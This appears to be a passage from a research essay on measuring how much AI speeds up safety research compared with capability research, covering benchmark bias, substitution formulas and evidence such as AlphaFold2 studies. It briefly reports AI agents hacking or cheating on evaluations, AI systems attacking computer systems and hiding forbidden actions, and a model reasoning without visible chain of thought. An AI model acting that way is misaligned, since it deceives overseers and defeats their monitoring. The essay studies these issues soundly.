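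METR found weaker evidence that the gap was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, well within the noise, when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

The agents had one attempt at each patch and couldn't respond to reviewers, whereas human developers normally do. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the best models of December 2026, so the 24-point gap may not hold for them.

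Automatic scores can also be too low. OpenAI notes that the tests in a coding benchmark may reject a valid solution because their writers wanted to check one particular change. METR looked for this problem in 27 issues and found it in one. Cheating can make scores too high. METR's June progress report (2026) describes runs in which the agent appeared to succeed at a long task but had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated.

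*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, which are closer to research than code patches are. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, even though two had the highest scores on Epoch's index. Work below that standard may still save an employee time, so the result doesn't rule out a speedup.

METR's evaluation-design task is even closer to safety research, and AI produced no useful designs in it. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar". Models were clearly below it a year earlier.

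Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark performance and real work across whole companies. Naam estimated the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. The estimate from benchmark scores was 33 times as long as the estimate from real work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long for Google. These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability, because people at work sometimes make vague or impossible requests, whereas most benchmark tasks have a known solution. The ratios also measure AI working by itself, and a person who corrects an agent halfway through may still finish much sooner than without it.

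Company data can also overrepresent work that is easy to evaluate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks assigned by the company's researchers. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but the figures exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 50 of 100 tasks had a clear outcome and 40 of those succeeded, the reported success rate would be 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Safety tasks may have unclear outcomes more often than capability tasks, in which case the figures would exclude a larger share of them.

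### Does the bias cancel in the comparison?

Capability research has unmeasured parts too. Benchmarks mostly test software engineering, and nobody has a quick way to score a choice of research direction. If studies overstate both speedups by the same factor, the errors cancel when the safety speedup is divided by the capability speedup.

By the formula above, the errors cancel when (1 − m)(s/u − 1) is the same in both fields, so the field with more unmeasured work must have a smaller gap between its measured and unmeasured speedups. The errors may not cancel even if both fields have unmeasured work and AI speeds up that work equally in each.

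The next table uses invented figures in which studies cover 40% of safety research and 70% of capability research, and find a tenfold speedup in both. The measured relative speedup is therefore 1 in every row.

| Speedup of unmeasured safety work | Speedup of unmeasured capability work | True relative speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 3.3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.34 |

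If AI doubles the speed of unmeasured work in both fields, safety research gains only 0.65 times as much as capability research, because more of its work is unmeasured. For the errors to cancel, AI would have to make unmeasured safety work 3.3 times as fast. If AI doubled the speed of unmeasured safety work but didn't help choose capability directions, safety research would gain slightly more than capability research.

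There is little evidence on this condition. OpenAI found that agents did a growing amount of every kind of research activity between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. This supports the objection because it suggests that AI gave little help with an important unmeasured part of capability research. But OpenAI's figures cover its whole research organisation, so they don't show whether its safety researchers used agents differently.

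How much this part matters also depends on how many hours researchers spend on it. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said coming up with ideas took little of their time, which would make the unmeasured share of capability research fairly small. Africa, by contrast, believed most of his safety team's research was stuck at the stage of turning vague concerns into precise questions. If these accounts are typical, the errors only partly cancel, and the measured relative speedup of safety research is too high. But the accounts come from a few people, and nobody collected them to compare the two fields.

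### Time freed for the rest

Another reply is that automating the checkable part gives people more time for the rest. frmsaul argues that if agents did number-go-up tasks, people could spend more time interpreting surprising results or studying questions that are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

The range already includes this benefit. In the example with 40% coverage, a project that took 100 hours takes 64 with AI if the unmeasured work gets no faster. The team can therefore complete 1.56 projects in 100 hours, spending 94 of those hours on unmeasured work instead of 60. Adding a further gain for the freed time would count the same benefit twice. The gain would be larger only if more thinking led to better results than the original mix of thinking and experiments.

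The calculation also assumes that the people whose time AI frees can do the remaining work. Suppose engineers did the 40 checkable hours and specialists in threat models did the other 60. If the engineers were half as productive as the specialists at the remaining work, the team would complete 1.29 projects in the same time instead of 1.56. If the engineers couldn't do it at all, the team would complete no more projects than before.

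Capability research also gains from freed time. If 70% of its work were checkable and AI made that part ten times as fast, AI would free 63 of every 100 hours, compared with 36 in the safety example. A small real example comes from OpenAI, where several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions and spent the time on other improvements to its systems.

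### Choosing tasks more fairly

Organisers can reduce the bias by sampling from researchers' actual work before deciding how to score it. For instance, they could pick random moments in the working week and record what each researcher was doing. A task that takes 20 hours would be ten times as likely to come up as one that takes two, whereas sampling titles from a list of projects would give both the same chance.

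They should also weight the results by the time spent on each task, because AI's success rate varies so much between tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The simple average is 52%. For a team that spent nine hours writing this code for every hour of monitoring, the weighted average would be about 30%.

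The weights must be hours of human work. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. These phases would be useful categories for a sample, but the amount of output in each doesn't measure human time, since an agent can write thousands of words of code while a person makes one decision. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), a follow-up in November, has a section on how researchers allocate their time, which is closer to the measure needed.

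Organisers also need to use the right formula for the hours they have. The bottleneck formula uses shares of the hours before AI. With AI, the checkable part of the 64-hour project takes only four hours, or about 6% of the time, and putting that 6% into the bottleneck formula would wrongly give an overall speedup of 1.06. For shares of present hours, the correct calculation is a weighted average of the speedups, 0.0625 × 10 + 0.9375 × 1, which gives 1.56 again.

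A fair sample will contain tasks that no program can score, so experts will have to grade those. METR's review of code patches shows one way to do this. Maintainers judged human and AI patches together without knowing which were which. Without the human patches, METR would have mistaken some of the reviewers' inconsistency for faults in the AI's work. A safety study could likewise mix AI-assisted evaluations with ones that people were timed writing without AI.

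Expert grading is slow, but even rough results would greatly narrow the range of possible overall speedups. If organisers could establish only that the unmeasured 60% had become between 1.5 and 2.5 times as fast, the overall speedup would lie between 2.3 and 3.6 instead of between 1.56 and 10. Trends will be harder to measure, and Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects this to remain true for tasks that are hard to verify.

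Finally, organisers should publish what they left out and why. For an invented safety project that takes 100 hours without AI, the list could look like this:

| Work | Hours without AI | Included? | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running standard tests on a new model | 25 | Yes | – |
| Tuning a detector for deception | 15 | Yes | – |
| Explaining an unexpected result | 20 | No | Nobody can say in advance what would count as finished |
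| Choosing which threat to test | 15 | No | Experts disagree about the right answer |
| Trying the detector on later models | 15 | No | The work is spread over months |
| Discussing and revising the conclusions | 10 | No | Several people share the work |

Organisers can fix some exclusions with more money, depending on why the work was left out. A longer study could measure how the detector performs on later models, which would raise the coverage from 40% to 55%. If AI had doubled the speed of those 15 hours of work, the lower end of the range would rise from 1.56 to 1.77. More money wouldn't make experts agree on which threat to test, so even a study that ran for years would have to report a range for that work.

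## Does AI assistance change which safety questions are studied?

A representative sample of today's research shows what researchers do now, but with better AI they might choose different projects. For example, a safety researcher might plan to spend a month working out what should count as deception, then decide to build tests for lying instead because an agent can build ten in a week. A study that gave her one task of each kind would measure both speedups accurately but miss her change of project, because the organisers chose the tasks.

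When AI makes one kind of work faster, researchers may do more of what they already did, such as running an evaluation on thirty models instead of three. They may also take on work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building a searchable display of every attack a monitor missed. And they may neglect work that AI helps with only a little, such as writing out an argument, if they take the extra hours from it. A count of finished work would include the extra evaluations and the display, but it wouldn't show what researchers had neglected.

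### An example with two kinds of work

Suppose a safety team splits 100 hours equally between benchmark work and conceptual work, and produces one unit of output per hour in each. AI then triples hourly output in benchmark work but doesn't affect conceptual work.

| | Benchmark hours | Conceptual hours | Benchmark output | Conceptual output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
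| With AI, same hours | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| With AI, hours shift | 80 | 20 | 240 | 20 | 260 |

If the team keeps its old schedule, its total output doubles. If it moves 30 hours to benchmark work, total output rises to 2.6 times its old level, but conceptual output falls by 60%. In both cases, a study of fixed tasks would report a threefold speedup on benchmark work and no speedup on conceptual work.

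The total of 260 treats a benchmark result and a conceptual result as interchangeable, which is the weighting problem again. Whether the shift helped depends on how far one kind of work can replace the other. Let B and C be the team's benchmark and conceptual output as multiples of their levels before AI. Forethought's formula for labour and computing power, with equal weights, also gives their combined value:

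value = (½B^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

As before, ε is the elasticity of substitution. The formula becomes the square root of B × C when ε is 1, and the smaller of B and C when ε is 0. The team's value before AI is always 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Value with AI, same hours | Value with AI, hours shift |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 1.99 |
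| 1 | 1.73 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| 0 (strict complements) | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The shift is better than the old schedule only if ε is above about 1.6. If ε is below about 0.7, the shift leaves the team worse off than before it had AI, even though the team produces 2.6 times as many units. In the strictest case, every test needs its own explanation of what it measures, so a team with 240 tests and 20 explanations has only 20 usable tests.

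### Evidence from other sciences

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75%. Checked against expert labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

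They then used another model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. To measure how wide a range of subjects a group of papers covers, they took 1,000 at random, found the average position and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times for AI papers and for other papers in each field. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. The AI papers were also spread less evenly across topics, and they covered a narrower range in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

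Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which Hao and colleagues interpret as researchers crowding around popular topics without much exchange. AI use was concentrated in topics with plentiful data and was almost unrelated to a topic's funding or earlier impact. In safety research, the equivalent might be topics with ready-made benchmarks and open models to test.

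This is weak evidence about safety research. Hao and colleagues left out computer science, their method misses AI use that a paper's title and abstract don't mention, and much of the AI they studied was older machine learning. They also say they can't fully establish cause and effect. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that any field covers fewer topics than it used to. AI papers may also look more alike than they are because their abstracts share terms such as "neural network".

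Studies of AlphaFold2 are better at isolating cause and effect. AlphaFold2 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which biologists otherwise work out through slow and expensive experiments. Biologists suddenly gained access to its predictions in July 2021, and the predictions were much more useful for some proteins than for others. Researchers can therefore compare how work on the two groups of proteins changed after the release.

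*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) studied 530,495 proteins. Where AlphaFold2 gave a confident prediction for the whole protein, laboratories added 41% more structures to the public archive. Additions for proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, but the number of proteins solved for the first time didn't increase, and these tended to be close relatives of proteins already solved. Laboratories learned more about how known proteins move and bind to other molecules, but found fewer new shapes.

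Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found a shift in the opposite direction in basic research that uses protein structures. Research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold2 rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. Early-stage drug research showed no such change.

Both results could be right, because AlphaFold2 may have drawn experimenters toward familiar proteins while allowing other biologists to study unfamiliar ones without waiting for an experiment. Looking for a similar effect in safety research would require studying the people who build on AI-assisted work as well as those who do it. For instance, agents might lead interpretability researchers to spend all their time on a few well-studied models, while the resulting tools helped auditors investigate many new ones.

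### What is known about safety research?

The closest evidence is Anthropic's August 2025 survey, in which staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, this was roughly 16% of everything they did. It included scaling up projects, writing documentation and tests, and exploring ideas that weren't worth exploring by hand. One researcher had many copies of Claude try different approaches to the same problem.

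The 27% is imprecise because the questionnaire behind it, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered five answers, each covering 20 percentage points. If the company averaged the midpoints, the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%. Enthusiasts may also be overrepresented, because about half of the 132 people responded to posts on internal message channels, and the rest to direct messages that most recipients didn't answer. The answers also weren't anonymous.

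The survey asked about new work but not about neglected work, and Anthropic couldn't tell how people used the time they saved. Staff reported the smallest gains on design and planning, which they mostly did themselves, but the published results don't show whether they spent less time on these tasks as a result.

In Anthropic's records of coding sessions, the pre-training team used 54.6% of its sessions to build new features. Much of this was running extra experiments, which looks like more of the same work. The alignment and safety team used 7.5% of its sessions to build interfaces, often to display data, and some of this was probably new work. But these figures cover only the type of coding, so they can't show whether a team changed its research questions.

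They are also shares, which can mislead here as in time logs. In the example with two kinds of work, conceptual research falls from 50% of the team's output to 25% when AI arrives, even if nobody changes their hours and the team does as much conceptual research as before.

Counts of people avoid this problem. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online catalogue of safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering neural networks. Repeating such estimates for every topic could reveal large movements of researchers between topics, but this range is so wide that the number could halve and still fall within it. The entry also does not cover how much these researchers use AI.

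There seems to be no published study linking safety researchers' use of AI to the questions they choose. Such a study would need to record each project's topic, hours and AI use before and after a team gained a new tool. It should also follow people who leave safety research. Chan and colleagues point out that automating routine work could give researchers more time for oversight, but that they might spend that time advancing capabilities instead.

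### Other reasons for changing direction

Even with those data, researchers could easily credit AI assistance with changes that had other causes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities over the previous year. The team had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into parts that people can interpret. It now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies how models think at other levels of detail.

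Several of the reasons concern how AI models behave. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at working out answers without writing down its reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. That makes monitoring a model's internal activity more urgent. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, a question well suited to interpretability research.

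Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, chosen partly to suit the team's strengths. The team also wanted to measure its progress empirically. AI can often speed up work more easily when progress is measurable in this way, so a team's choice of direction can affect how much AI helps it, and AI's help can also affect which direction the team chooses.

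Comparisons of safety research before and after the release of a more capable model are hard to interpret because the release gives researchers both a better assistant and a new system to worry about. AlphaFold2, by contrast, gave biologists a new tool without changing the proteins they studied. If safety researchers spend more time on monitoring after a release, the assistant may have made monitoring easier, or the new system may have made it more necessary.

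### How to detect a shift

Before researchers get a new tool, organisers could ask each of them to list their planned projects for the next six months, with expected hours, and the projects they would add if they had twice as many staff. Six months later, the organisers would compare these lists with time logs. Extra hours on a planned project would suggest that researchers were doing more of the same work. If they had worked on a project from the list of extras, the tool probably made it feasible. If nobody had started a planned project, the researcher would explain why, since another team might have already answered the question.

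They could also track the share of hours that goes to each topic and summarise the diversity of topics in one number:

effective number of topics = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

Here each p is one topic's share of the hours. An equal split between two topics gives 2, and a split of 80 to 20 gives 1.65. Using hours instead of papers or results is important because, in the example, a calculation based on output would show diversity falling from 2 to 1.75 even if nobody changed their hours.

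A team can also narrow its work within a topic, such as by using the same kind of test in every study of deception. The distance measure that Hao and colleagues used could detect this if each year's sample has the same number of papers, because larger samples are more likely to include an unusual paper and so would look broader. Abstracts written by AI may also resemble one another in style, so comparing short summaries written by people in a standard format would be safer. The same measures would suit projects run by automated agents, which often converged on a few ideas in Anthropic's experiments.

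Finding out whether AI caused a shift would require randomizing access to it. Few researchers would now give up AI completely, but a company could give some teams a new model several months before others, choosing the order at random. The teams still waiting could study the model but not use it as an assistant, so a difference between the groups' choices of projects would probably come from the assistance. The delay would have to be long enough for teams to finish old projects and choose new ones.

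Such a trial would need many teams. Suppose the share of hours spent on conceptual work has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across teams. Detecting a 30-point shift, as in the example, would take about 14 teams, and a 15-point shift would take about 56. If teams' shares before and during the trial had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier share would reduce the 56 teams to about 20.

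Teams also respond to one another. If teams with the new model moved into benchmark work, the others might take up the conceptual questions those teams had dropped. The difference between the groups would then be larger than the shift that occurs when everyone has the model. Organisers could watch for this by checking whether the teams without the model had departed from their plans.

### Could the shift be sensible?

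People usually do more of something when it gets easier, and researchers may be right to do so. A safety team might have a backlog of useful evaluations that it lacked the resources to build. Researchers can also run experiments on some questions they had only argued about, as they have with some ideas about deceptive AI. Hao and colleagues accept that crowding into the same topics can help, because more people repeat and extend important results.

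But faster benchmark work doesn't always justify spending more hours on it. In the example, the most valuable ratio of benchmark hours to conceptual hours is 3^(ε−1). The 80 to 20 split is best if ε is about 2.26. If ε is 1, the team should keep its original hours. If ε is 0.5, it should cut benchmark work to about 37 hours and spend the other 63 on conceptual questions. It would still produce more than twice as many benchmark results as before AI, and the combined value would be 1.61, compared with 1.50 under the original hours and 0.74 under the 80 to 20 split.

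Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. He argues that if automated empirical work becomes plentiful before other kinds of alignment work, complementary work becomes more important, such as better specifying what agents should measure and aim for.

Researchers may not choose the split that is best for the field, because they don't receive all the benefits of their work. Mohnen and Gans make this point about laboratories. A structure from an unexplored family of proteins could help train later AI systems, but the laboratory that pays for the experiment gains little from that. In safety research, someone who publishes five benchmark papers may get a better job than someone who spends the same year finding a threat everyone else had missed.

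One way to check a team's choice is to compare the benchmark project it barely thought worth doing with the best conceptual project it dropped. If the team has divided its time well, an extra hour on either project should be worth about the same. With the 80 to 20 split and an ε of 1, an hour of conceptual work would be worth four times as much as an hour of benchmark work. Outside experts could judge such pairs without knowing which project the team had chosen. They would disagree about some pairs, but if they nearly always preferred the dropped project, the team has probably moved too much time to benchmark work.
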